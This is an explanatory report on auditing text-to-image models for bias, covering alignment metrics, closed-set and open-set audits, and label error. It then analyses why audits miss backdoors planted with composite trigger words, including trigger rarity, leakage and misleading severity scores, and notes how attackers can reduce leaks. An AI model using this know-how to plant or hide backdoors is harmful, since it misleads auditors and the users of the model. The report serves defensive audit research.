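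DEPICT also starts with yes-or-no questions that a model writes from the prompt. The vision-language model then answers each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. If p and p′ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the picture, and q and q′ are those from the prompt, then

agreement = p·q + p′·q′

weight = |q − q′|

DEPICT's score is mainly a weighted average of the agreements, combined with the answer to a single question about the whole prompt. If q is 0.98 and q′ is 0.02 for "Is the president writing?", that question gets a weight of 0.96, the difference between the two. If someone adds "Is the president wearing a red tie?", which the prompt doesn't settle, q and q′ might both be 0.5, and the weight would be zero. Ramos and colleagues designed the weighting to remove ambiguous and irrelevant questions. This makes sense for measuring alignment, but here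 it would remove the one question that could reveal the bias.

The model might instead treat anything the prompt doesn't mention as absent. It would then answer "no" based on the prompt, so a red tie in the picture would lower the score. But a blue tie or glasses would also lower it if someone asked about them, and every picture of a president must include some details that the prompt doesn't mention.

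DEPICT would help if the user had mentioned the attribute. If a user asks for a president without a tie, a tie in the image is an alignment error, and the agreement rule raised accuracy on captions with negations from 19% to 88%. But few people write prompts that rule out a bias they don't know about.

Other recent metrics have the same limit. *WeGenBench* (2026) takes its checklist from the prompt and adds a broader judgement of whether the picture fits the prompt's meaning. One grading instruction in *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) is "does the image match the prompt?", with full marks for a perfect match. Even research on hallucination in image models often defines it narrowly. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), an attribute counts as wrong only if it conflicts with something explicitly specified in the prompt.

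Kasaei and Rohban argue that alignment therefore gives only a lower bound on how well a model performs, and that evaluations should also examine what the model adds. They propose categories for these additions (objects, attributes and relations) but no way to score them. A practical evaluation would need many pictures per prompt and a way to choose which unrequested details to check.

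## How are image models audited for bias?

A bias audit generates many pictures from prompts that leave some detail open, then counts how the model fills it in. Most audits follow the same steps:

1. Choose prompts that don't specify the attribute, such as "a photo of a doctor" for gender.
2. Generate many pictures per prompt, each from a different seed.
3. Label the attribute in every picture, usually with a classifier or a vision-language model.
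4. Compare the resulting shares with a standard, such as equal numbers of men and women.

The number of pictures limits what an audit can find. If a model draws men and women equally often, women will usually make up between about 28% and 72% of a sample of 20 pictures, and between about 47% and 53% of a sample of 1,000. Twenty pictures are enough to recognise a model that draws only men, but not one that draws men 60% of the time.

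An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor pools pictures from different prompts. Suppose a model draws only men for "a doctor" and only women for "a nurse". If the auditor pools equal numbers of pictures from the two prompts, half show women and the model looks balanced, but scoring each prompt separately shows that both are completely skewed.

### Audits with a fixed list of attributes

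A closed-set audit checks attributes that the auditor chose in advance. Two early examples are *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, and *DALL-Eval*, by Cho and colleagues. Luccioni and colleagues used the prompt "Photo portrait of X", where X was an occupation from US labour statistics. According to *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they identified gender and ethnicity with captioning and question-answering models, and found that Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 favoured white people and men. Cho and colleagues measured social bias through gender, skin tone and other visible attributes.

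The auditor then subtracts the desired share from the measured one. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) reproduces labour statistics in which women make up 79.2% of US teachers. If 95 of 100 generated teachers are women, their share is about 16 percentage points above the real one, so the model amplifies an existing imbalance.

Recent image models vary widely on bias tests. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias* (2025) compares many models and reports that the best one weakened gender stereotypes and came close to parity. The paper interprets this variation as a sign that strong bias results from design choices and isn't inevitable.

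Closed-set audits use the same questions every time, so an auditor can rank models or check whether a new version has improved, and can make the estimate more precise by generating more pictures. But they measure only the attributes chosen in advance. An audit of gender and skin tone would miss Cohen and colleagues' findings that FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast open model, often draws nurses wearing masks and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws most nurses in black and white.

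### How OpenAI tested an image generator

Developers run closed-set audits too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes one for the image generator that the company built into GPT-4o. The prompts asked for individuals ("a happy person", "a doctor") or groups ("generate an image of three construction workers"), and OpenAI checked gender, race and skin tone. It reported three measures for each:

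- the share of people in each category
- the share of prompts that produced more than one category across 20 pictures
- the Shannon entropy, which is 0 if everyone falls into one category and 1 if all categories are equally common

The table shows the results for individuals, with the older DALL·E 3 for comparison.

| Attribute | Model | Most common category | Entropy | Prompts with mixed results |
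|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | DALL·E 3 | 86% male | 0.17 | 35% |
| Gender | GPT-4o | 79% male | 0.27 | 46% |
| Race | DALL·E 3 | 90% white | 0.13 | 52% |
| Race | GPT-4o | 67% white | 0.36 | 85% |
| Skin tone | DALL·E 3 | 90% light | 0.18 | 61% |
| Skin tone | GPT-4o | 59% light | 0.50 | 96% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but the gender results are more lopsided than "79% male" suggests. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, all 20 pictures would show the same gender for only about 1% of prompts (0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.009). The actual figure was 54%. The reported entropy of 0.27 is also well below the 0.74 of a 79/21 split, so it is almost certainly an average over prompts, most of which produced nearly all men or nearly all women. The model seems to treat many descriptions of people as if they specified a gender.

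The measure of mixed results is lenient, since one exception in 20 pictures makes a prompt's results count as mixed. A model with a 5% chance of drawing a woman in each picture would produce mixed results for 64% of prompts, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. The three measures are therefore more informative together than any one alone.

OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, adding variety where history or the prompt rules it out. For prompts such as "The founding fathers", GPT-4o produced the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL·E 3 did so 92% of the time. The company doesn't claim that any particular mix of people is correct for the other prompts.

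OpenAI's later documents don't include such a test. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often the safety system stopped images that broke the company's rules, in tests with prompts designed to produce them. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does the same for the next version and separates the results into categories such as sexual content, hate and violence. Neither gives figures for the gender, race or skin tone of people in ordinary pictures. OpenAI may still measure these internally, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the improvement over DALL·E 3 continued.

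### Letting a language model choose the attributes

An open-set audit doesn't need a list of attributes in advance. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) describes one that combines a language model, the image model under test and a vision-language model.

The language model reads captions and proposes attributes that each one leaves unspecified, along with a question and possible answers. For a caption about a chef in a kitchen, it might propose gender, with the question "Is the chef a man or a woman?" The system discards a proposal if the caption already answers the question. The image model then generates pictures from the captions, and the vision-language model answers the question for every picture. For each attribute, D'Incà and colleagues used 100 captions and 10 pictures per caption, or 1,000 pictures.

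The severity score is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the answers:

severity = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p·log p

Here K is the number of possible answers and p is the share of pictures that received each one. Suppose 90% of the chefs are men and 10% are women. With logarithms to base 2, H = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 and log K = 1, so the severity is 0.53. For an even split, H = 1 and the severity is 0. Severity rises slowly at first as the split becomes less even. It is only 0.19 for a 75/25 split and reaches 1 when the model always draws men.

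OpenAI's entropy runs the other way, so GPT-4o's 0.27 for gender corresponds to a severity of 0.73.

This score uses an even split as its standard. That may be reasonable for gender, but it makes less sense for many of the attributes a language model could propose. If a tenth of the people in a model's pictures wear hats, the question "Is the person wearing a hat?" gets a severity of 0.53, the same as if nine-tenths did, though most people would find only the second result strange. The score is therefore better used as a reason for someone to look at the pictures than as proof that the model is biased.

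An open-set audit can cover more attributes than a closed-set one because a language model proposes them, so nobody has to list them in advance. But the language model receives only the captions, so its proposals can't respond to patterns in the images. If the image model keeps producing black-and-white pictures of nurses, for example, that pattern can't lead the language model to propose checking for it. The proposed attributes also tend to be broad. Cai and colleagues say OpenBias was not designed for details as fine as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo, and they measured its accuracy on their planted biases at 31.1%.

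### Searching for prompts that expose bias

D'Incà and colleagues audit a model using the captions they start with. Cohen and colleagues instead search for the prompts on which a model is most biased, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them.

A language model first writes 15 short prompts. The system scores each one for bias and keeps the five worst. The language model then writes two variations of each, for example turning "a doctor" into "a nurse" or "a dentist", and adds five new random prompts to make 15 again. Each prompt needs 15 pictures, so 25 rounds require about 5,600 pictures.

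#### Scoring a prompt without naming the bias

To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 more specific versions of it, such as "a photo of a female doctor" or "a photo of a doctor in a busy emergency room". These stand for the range of pictures a person might expect. CLIP then measures the similarity S between every version and every picture, and the score is

bias score = ½ (Q{best match of each text} + Q{best match of each picture}) / average of S

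The first term is low if some texts have no picture that fits them, and the second is low if some pictures fit none of the texts. Q takes a value near the bottom of each list, in practice the fourth lowest of 15. A lower score means more bias.

For example, suppose there are only two texts and two pictures, with invented similarities, and Q returns the lowest value.

| Text | Two men: picture 1 | Two men: picture 2 | A man and a woman: picture 1 | A man and a woman: picture 2 |
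|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A male doctor" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "A female doctor" | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

When both pictures show men, the best match for "a female doctor" has a similarity of only 0.22, but every picture still matches a text at 0.30. These two values average 0.26, and dividing by the overall average of 0.26 gives a score of 1.00. When the pictures show a man and a woman, every text and every picture has a match of 0.30, so the score is 0.30 / 0.26 = 1.15. In the actual experiments, the worst prompts the search found had average scores between about 1.014 and 1.017, depending on the model.

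Using the fourth-lowest value makes the score less sensitive to one odd text, but up to three missing concepts may then have no effect on the first term. If a model never draws a female doctor but matches the other 14 texts well, its score will be only slightly worse. The system also lists the four worst-matched texts, so a reader could still notice the missing women. That happened with FLUX.1 Schnell, which drew no female doctors in 15 pictures.

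The texts also limit what the audit can detect. The 15 versions of "a photo of a doctor" that Cohen and colleagues print include a male and a female doctor and various rooms and instruments, but none mentions race, skin tone or age. A model that drew only white doctors would not score lower on this prompt. An auditor can fix this by telling the language model to vary those attributes, but that again requires knowing what to look for.

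#### What the search found

Many of the results concern scenery. In one case, FLUX.1 Schnell always drew a playing dog on grass, and in another, Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew violets in close-up. Missing settings were the most common type of gap in all four models. When Cohen and colleagues restricted the search to gender, race and age, they found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists and one for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light hair.

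Cohen and colleagues also ran OpenBias on 200 of the prompts they had found, and it proposed only 19 distinct attributes for all of them. They give several examples of bias it missed:

- For a person wearing purple and black striped socks, it asked only whether the socks were purple or black. The pictures showed just the socks, never the rest of the person or the surroundings.
- For a person holding a hot dog, it asked about the person's gender, age and activity, although the pictures contained no visible person who could answer to those descriptions.
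- For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it considered the type of animal and the material of the basket, then discarded both because the caption specified them. That left nothing to check.

The examples show why a bias can be missed when no question covers it, but not how often this happens, because Cohen and colleagues picked cases that their own score had flagged and OpenBias had not. It would be just as useful to examine biases that OpenBias finds and their score misses.

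#### Does the score measure bias?

One test used portraits of people in 40 occupations, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Cohen and colleagues ranked the occupations by bias score and compared the ranking with how one-sided each occupation is in US labour statistics. Their rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for *Stable Bias* and 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 occupations, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Replacing CLIP with two other image-text models lowered the correlation to 0.63 and 0.62.

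This test is also indirect, because how well an audit does depends on whether the model's skew follows the labour market. If a model drew men in every occupation, even an accurate audit would find no link between the two.

In a second test, people saw two prompts, each with 15 pictures, and chose the set that seemed less biased in details the prompt hadn't specified. One prompt came from the search and the other was random. Each of the 40 pairs got 30 answers, and a majority chose the search prompt's pictures as less biased in only four pairs. This is better evidence that the score measures something people recognise as bias, at least when the skew is strong enough to make 15 pictures look alike.

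### Metrics for a whole model

Some auditors want to measure a model's bias in general rather than for one attribute or prompt. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Vice and colleagues, introduced three metrics for this. A captioning model called BLIP describes each generated image, and software compares the objects named in the caption with those in the prompt.

**Distribution bias** measures how evenly objects appear across all the pictures. The software sorts the objects by how often they appear, rescales the counts so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and calculates the area under the resulting curve:

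B_D = Σ (ñᵢ + ñᵢ₊₁) / 2

Here ñᵢ is the rescaled count of object i. If five objects appear 11, 9, 7, 5 and 1 times, the rescaled counts are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the area is 2.3. If they appear 11, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times instead, the area is 0.8, because one object dominates. Despite the metric's name, a higher value means less bias.

**Jaccard hallucination** measures how far the objects in a picture differ from those in the prompt:

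H_J = average of 1 − (objects in both) / (objects in either)

For the prompt "a picture of an apple on a table", a picture with an apple, a table and a knife shares two of three objects with the prompt, so it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A picture with a table and a knife but no apple shares only one of the three, so it scores 0.67. The metric counts both added and missing objects, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone which occurred.

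**Generative miss rate** is the share of pictures that a CLIP-based classifier doesn't recognise as what the prompt asked for. Like other alignment scores, it measures whether pictures match the prompt, so it misses the same biases.

The prompts in the original study described "a person" without giving a gender, but the captions for the Kandinsky model contained "man" 2,033 times and "woman" 536 times. For Stable Diffusion, the counts were 1,326 and 940. A method can therefore find a social bias without a list of social attributes, provided the captions mention the relevant attribute.

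#### A survey of 103 models

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied these metrics to 103 models from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They generated three pictures of each of 100 objects per model and combined the results into one number:

B_log = −[ln B_D + ln(1 − H_J) + ln(1 − M_G)]

M_G is the miss rate, and a higher total means more bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had B_D = 11.73, H_J = 0.562 and M_G = 0, so its total was −(2.46 − 0.83 + 0) = −1.64.

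The average score was about −1.60 for general-purpose models and for those tuned for realistic photographs, but about −1.15 for models tuned for art or animation. Vice and colleagues explain that many of the art and animation models draw a particular style or character whatever the prompt. In the most extreme case, the miss rate was 79%. A model's makers may have intended this behaviour, so a high score can reflect a speciality as well as an unwanted skew.

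The average hallucination score was 0.55. Vice and colleagues interpret this as a 55% overlap between requested and generated objects, but their formula gives an overlap of 45%. If a prompt names one object, one additional object in each picture would produce roughly this score. For example, if the prompt mentioned only an apple and the picture showed an apple on a table, the table would count as the additional object.

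The survey also concludes that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. Stable Diffusion's score fell from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in version 3.5 Large. However, Stable Diffusion XL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5 Large, scored −1.45, the worst of the four.

Cohen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Of their four models, the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was the least biased, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. Vice and colleagues used only three pictures per prompt, so they mainly learned how varied a model's pictures are across different objects and how many unrequested things they contain. Cohen and colleagues measured how varied 15 pictures from the same prompt are. A newer model could follow instructions more closely, and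 so add fewer unrequested things, while producing nearly the same picture every time.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Raising classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes a model follow the prompt more strictly, increased the bias scores of three versions of Stable Diffusion. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the model's users.

These general metrics are easy to use because they need only prompts and images. An auditor can test a model with 300 images and no expertise in its design. Even so, the survey covered only a small fraction of the about 56,000 text-to-image models available on Hugging Face at the time.

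### How far can the labels be trusted?

All these audits depend on software that recognises what is in a picture. A generated person has no actual gender, age or race, so labels for these traits can only record how the person looks to an observer.

D'Incà and colleagues compared their vision-language model's answers with those of FairFace, a classifier trained to recognise gender, age and race in faces. The two agreed on 93% of labels for gender, 72% for age and 56% for race. FairFace also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Still, a race audit can't support fine distinctions when its labels change this much with the choice of software. D'Incà and colleagues also compared their results with people's judgements, and the most common category was the same in 67% of cases.

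Even a modest error rate can distort a result. Suppose 90% of a model's chefs are men and the labeller gets the gender wrong in 7% of pictures of either sex. It will count

0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 84.4%

as men, and the severity score will fall from 0.53 to 0.38. Random errors like these make a skewed model look more balanced. If the labeller mistakes women for men more often than the reverse, the result could shift in either direction.

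Labelling errors distort the measured frequency of rare attributes more. If an attribute appears in 1% of pictures and the labeller is wrong 7% of the time, it will report the attribute in about 8% of them, and almost nine in ten of those reports will be false. An auditor who checks hundreds of unusual details will get many false alarms unless a person looks at the flagged pictures.

Some questions have no good answer. In the comparison by Cohen and colleagues, OpenBias generated questions about the height of the grass around a lioness and the age of a boy whose face was covered in paint, and the vision-language model couldn't answer them reliably. A system that makes the model choose from a fixed set of answers will count the model's guesses along with its other answers.

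Captions avoid leading questions but leave out most of what a picture contains. If BLIP describes "a man sitting at a desk", his glasses and the colour of the wall don't enter the metrics. In their 2025 survey, Vice and colleagues also removed common colour words from the captions, including "red", "yellow" and "blue", because these often raised the hallucination score without indicating a real problem. This makes the average more sensible, but the metrics can no longer detect a model's preference for those colours.

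The similarity scores used by Cohen and colleagues don't require questions or captions, but they can capture only differences that CLIP detects. Comparing two models with the same labeller cancels the labeller's mistakes only if it makes the same mistakes on both models' images, which LLaVA didn't do with Einstein's top hat.

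## Why does a bias audit miss a bias that needs a trigger?

An audit can miss the bald president in a red tie in three ways. The auditor may never use a prompt that contains both "president" and "writing". If such a prompt comes up, the auditor may check gender and skin tone but not baldness or ties. And an auditor who counts the red ties correctly may still not know how many the untampered model would have drawn. Finding the right prompt takes by far the most work. Once somebody has found it, the other two problems are fairly easy to solve.

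### Prompts without the trigger

Many auditors build their prompts from a template, which can rule out a composite trigger. "Photo portrait of X", with an occupation as X, never contains the word "writing", so it can't activate a backdoor that needs that word, however many images the auditor generates. The survey of 103 models by Vice and colleagues would also miss a composite trigger, because each prompt named only one object.

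An audit that uses real captions has a chance, but a small one. Naseh and colleagues counted how often their trigger words appear together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They found "president" with "writing" in 1,005 captions, or about 1 in 400,000. If p is the share of captions that contain the pair and an auditor draws n captions at random, the chance of drawing at least one is

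P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

OpenBias uses 100 captions per attribute, so 3,000 captions would cover 30 attributes. With p = 1,005 / 400,000,000 and n = 3,000, P is 0.75%. To find how many captions give a 95% chance, set P to 0.95 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 1.2 million

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Trigger words | Captions with both | Chance of meeting the pair in 3,000 captions | Captions needed for a 95% chance |
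|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, eating | 1,873 | 1.4% | 640,000 |
| president, writing | 1,005 | 0.75% | 1.2 million |
| doctor, reading | 791 | 0.6% | 1.5 million |
| Einstein, writing | 88 | 0.07% | 14 million |
| professor, cinematic | 7 | 0.005% | 171 million |

These figures assume that the auditor's captions resemble those in LAION-400M and that only the exact words activate the backdoor. The second assumption is too strict. Naseh and colleagues tried related words on the model that depicts doctors as dark-skinned when they are reading. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" or "physician", or "reading" with "studying" or "reviewing", still produced dark skin in 72% to 79% of pictures, compared with 80.8% for the original words. If ten such pairs worked and each were as common as "doctor" with "reading", an auditor would need about 150,000 captions instead of 1.5 million, which is still far more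 than audits normally use.

A trigger is much easier to find if the auditor already suspects one of its words. In the collection of Midjourney prompts described earlier, 2 of the 6,181 prompts with "president" also contained "writing". At that rate, an auditor would need about 9,300 prompts with "president" for a 95% chance of including one with both words. If the two words occurred independently, about 1,600 would be enough.

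Even an audit that includes the trigger may dilute its effect. Suppose one caption in a set of 100 contains both words, and the auditor generates 10 pictures per caption. The backdoor adds about five bald presidents in red ties to the 1,000 pictures, which raises their share of the total by half a percentage point. The auditor would have to score each caption separately to notice the increase.

### Once the prompt is known

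Now suppose the auditor knows the trigger words and the planted attribute, and has a clean copy of the model. Naseh and colleagues measured bias rates of 12.0% for the clean model and 64.6% for the tampered one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pictures needed from each model:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.120, p₂ is 0.646, and p̄ is their average, 0.383. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.282 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 90%. The result is

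n = (1.347 + 0.741)² / 0.2767 ≈ 15.8

so 16 pictures from each model are enough. About 2 of the 16 from the clean model would show a bald president in a red tie, compared with about 10 from the tampered one.

This calculation assumes that the labels are correct and that each picture comes from a different prompt with the trigger, because the bias rate varies between prompts. The formula is only approximate for samples this small, and a corrected version gives 20.

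Checking many attributes on a known prompt takes few extra pictures. An auditor who tests 1,000 attributes at a 5% risk of a false alarm each will find about 50 that look suspicious by chance, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 raises the number of pictures needed from 16 to roughly 50. The auditor can use the same pictures for every attribute and have a vision-language model check them.

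Each prompt needs its own pictures, so comparing the two models on 1.2 million captions, with 16 pictures from each model per caption, would take 38 million pictures. At a 5% threshold, the comparison would also flag about 60,000 harmless captions.

### Attributes nobody asks about

A closed-set audit of gender, age and skin tone covers three of the six biases that Naseh and colleagues measured: the female professor, the old Chinese person and the dark-skinned doctor. It doesn't check for Einstein's top hat, the yellow wall, or the president's head and tie. Only three of the 17 biases that Cai and colleagues planted concern gender, race or age.

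OpenBias can check for more biases because a language model proposes its questions. Cai and colleagues tested it on 30 images per category, which people had selected because they clearly showed the planted attribute. OpenBias therefore did not have to find a prompt that triggers the bias. A language model then judged whether OpenBias had identified the bias.

| Category | Examples | OpenBias accuracy |
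|---|---|---|
| General biases | gender, race, age | 46.6% |
| Headwear | fedora, bandana | 15.6% |
| Hairstyles | spiky hair, bald | no score |
| Facial features | moustache, blue eyes | no score |
| Accessories | red tie, sleeve tattoo | no score |

The average accuracy of 31.1% mentioned earlier is the mean of the only two available scores. Counting the other three categories as zero would lower it to 12.4%, but would treat missing scores as failures. Cai and colleagues left those scores out partly because OpenBias evaluates a whole set of outputs. Their paper also presents a competing detector, so they had a stake in the comparison.

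The low score for headwear would make sense if the audit included no question about hats. From a caption about a doctor reading, a language model is likely to generate a question about gender but unlikely to generate one about a bandana. A missing question is a less convincing explanation for the 46.6%, because gender, race and age would be among the first attributes a language model suggested for a picture of a person.

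An auditor can also look for a difference without naming an attribute. Naseh and colleagues took 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun, and sorted the model's compressed images into two groups by similarity. For the dark-skinned doctor, they report that prompts with both words made up 28.1% and 70.2% of the two groups in the backdoored model, but a more even 42.6% and 58.7% in the clean one. They describe these figures as the distribution of the triggered prompts across the groups, but then each pair should add up to 100%. The figures for the top hat add up to only 70.7% and 77.1%, so the evidence is hard to interpret. The auditor must also know the trigger words in advance.

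### No standard of what is normal

In the clean model's pictures, 43.9% of the Chinese people eating look old. An auditor who finds a rate of 68.8% in another model's pictures might well suspect tampering, but detecting that difference of about 25 percentage points takes 82 pictures from each model instead of 16.

Without a clean model, the auditor needs another standard, and an even split is a particularly bad one here. The table applies OpenBias's severity formula, which gives 0 for an even split, to the rates Naseh and colleagues measured. It treats each attribute as a yes-or-no question. Every prompt contained the whole trigger.

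| Planted attribute | Bias rate, clean | Bias rate, tampered | Severity, clean | Severity, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Chinese person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Bald president, red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 0.43 | 0.00 |

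The severity fell in five of the six cases, so the tampered model would look less biased than the clean one. This happens because these backdoors make an uncommon attribute appear in roughly half the pictures or somewhat more, and the formula treats half as ideal. OpenBias often offers more than two answers, which would change the numbers, but any score that treats an even split as ideal can mislead in the same way.

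Web photographs are also a poor standard for judging a model. Naseh and colleagues found that only 58 of the 1,873 images in LAION-400M with "Chinese" and "eating" in the caption (3.1%) showed an old person. An auditor who expected the clean model to match that rate would conclude that someone had tampered with it.

If no clean copy is available, a related model can serve as a rough substitute. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, dark-skinned doctors appeared in 13.2% of pictures from an untampered SDXL-Turbo (a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL), 18.2% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 26.9% from Stable Diffusion 3. A rate of 80.8% would stand out against any of these, but a planted bias that added only 10 percentage points would not, because the clean models differ by as much as 13.7 points.

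### OpenBias on a backdoored model

Naseh and colleagues also ran OpenBias on the model they had backdoored to generate dark-skinned doctors. They generated about 22,000 images and had a vision-language model answer a question about each, which took several hours. OpenBias ranks the attributes it has checked by severity, and race didn't rank near the top in either scoring mode. They conclude that current methods struggle to detect the bias when the trigger is unknown.

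OpenBias did check race, so a missing question can't explain this result. The prompts could explain it, because they may never have contained both trigger words, "doctor" and "reading". At the usual 10 pictures per caption, 22,000 images would come from 2,200 captions. If the two words appear together as rarely as in LAION-400M, the chance that any of these captions contained both is about 0.4%. The standard used to judge bias could also explain the result, because the severity for the dark-skinned doctor barely changes even when every prompt contains the trigger.

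The experiment supports the claim that OpenBias misses this bias in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the bias is hard to measure. Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations, one on the clean model with the same captions and one on both models with captions that contain the trigger.

### When one trigger word is enough

Composite triggers don't always work as the attacker intends. The next table shows how the bias rate changed when a prompt contained only one of the trigger words or neither.

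| Planted attribute | No trigger word: clean → tampered | One trigger word, average of the two: clean → tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Bald president, red tie | 0% → 0% | 4.4% → 9.8% |
| Old Chinese person | 12.2% → 14.1% | 27.6% → 36.2% |
| Female professor | 6.4% → 7.0% | 15.3% → 48.8% |
| Yellow wall | 6.8% → 6.8% | 19.9% → 21.7% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 7.3% → 7.7% | 13.2% → 32.6% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 3.5% → 4.5% | 6.6% → 9.9% |

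Prompts with neither trigger word reveal very little about the bias. Reliably detecting even the largest change, from 12.2% to 14.1%, would take about 6,600 pictures from each model.

The leak is much larger for the female professor. With "professor" alone, the share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7%. Audits of occupations and gender routinely use prompts like "a photo of a professor", and 23 pictures from each model would be enough to detect a change of this size.

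But the auditor might welcome the change. If the target is equal numbers of men and women, the clean model draws 35 percentage points too few women, and the tampered model draws less than 10 points too many. OpenBias's severity score would fall from 0.40 to 0.03, so someone choosing on this evidence would choose the tampered model. The result becomes suspicious only if the auditor asks why a copy of a familiar model draws four times as many female professors when nobody claims to have corrected its gender bias.

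Naseh and colleagues list the leak from "professor" as a limitation of their attack, but they also found that an attacker can reduce such leaks by including more ordinary examples with only one trigger word. Some of their other backdoors already leak very little. If a prompt contains only one trigger word, an auditor would need about 470 pictures from each model to detect the change in how often presidents appear bald and wearing red ties, and about 11,000 to detect the change in how often walls are yellow.

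### What general metrics register

*Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* tests audit metrics directly on planted bias. The researchers imagined a marketing agency that wants to promote three brands, and tampered with four models so that "burger" produced McDonald's branding, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola. Each trigger was a single common word, which makes these backdoors easier to activate than backdoors with a composite trigger.

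A general test used 369 prompts about people with objects or occupations, and only 2.4% of these, or about nine, contained a trigger. A second test used 192 captions that all contained a trigger, taken from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The table shows the distribution bias metric, on which a higher value means less bias.

| Model | General prompts: untampered → tampered | Triggered prompts: untampered → tampered |
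|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 12.1 → 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 5.7 → 7.8 | 14.1 → 8.2 |
| Kandinsky | 4.5 → 9.2 | 10.7 → 5.5 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 6.7 → 6.9 | 10.4 → 9.1 |

The metric correctly rated all four tampered models as more biased on triggered prompts, but rated them as less biased on general prompts. The researchers point out that the untampered models already drew far too many men, and say they expected no clear trend because the general prompts contained so few triggers. The extra cups and brand colours may also have made the mix of objects more even.

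The experiment also included more extreme versions of the tampered models, in which the brands could appear without a trigger. On triggered prompts, these all scored worse than the ordinary tampered models, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell further, to 3.7. On general prompts, the extreme version of DeepFloyd-IF scored 14.9, which made it the least biased of all 12 models by this metric.

The other two metrics did better: Jaccard hallucination (added and missing objects) and the miss rate (unrecognised pictures) both rose for all four models, even on general prompts. However, some increases were tiny. DeepFloyd-IF's miss rate rose from 0.4% to 1.0%, still below the 1.6% of the untampered Stable Diffusion 1.5. An auditor would have needed a clean copy of DeepFloyd-IF to notice the change.

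The objects listed in the captions reveal more than any of the scores. In the general test of Stable Diffusion 1.5, "cup" appeared 31 times for the untampered model and 223 times for the tampered one, and "green", the colour of the Starbucks logo, went from 29 to 212. The triggered prompts can't account for all these cups. The researchers generated 72,709 images for 12 models across both tests, or about 6,000 per model, and only 2.4% of those, about 145, would have come from triggered prompts. The backdoor must have added cups to some pictures whose prompts contained no trigger.

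On triggered prompts, the bias is obvious from the word counts. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0 to 933, Starbucks from 1 to 633, and Coca-Cola from 0 to 475. The counts revealed the bias because the captioning model recognises these logos and names them. It would be less likely to mention that a man is bald or that the wall behind him is yellow.

### Would searching for prompts help?

The search by Cohen and colleagues looks for prompts on which a model is biased. They tested it on natural biases, and there is good reason to doubt that it would find most biases planted with a trigger.

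One reason is that the search examines few prompts. It runs 25 rounds of 15, or at most 375 prompts, and 375 random captions from LAION-400M would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one with both "president" and "writing". Unlike random sampling, the search varies the most promising prompts, so it could move from "a professor" to "a professor, cinematic" if "professor" already had a bad score.

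But the score measures a lack of variety, and the backdoor makes pictures of professors more varied by adding women to a set that was mostly men. The search would then be less likely to keep "a professor" than with the clean model. The score hardly changes for the bald president because it compares pictures with 15 written versions of the prompt, which might mention an office, a desk or a female president but probably not hair or ties. A bald man in a red tie matches "a president writing in an office" about as well as any other man. Meanwhile, the search can find plenty of natural biases whose pictures vary much less.

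A different score could solve part of this problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that their search works with any objective, and they demonstrated this by searching for prompts that produce red, green or blue images. Finding them typically took four rounds. An auditor with a clean copy of the model could search for prompts on which the clean and suspect models produce the most different images. That search would not require a list of attributes or a judgement about the right mix of people.

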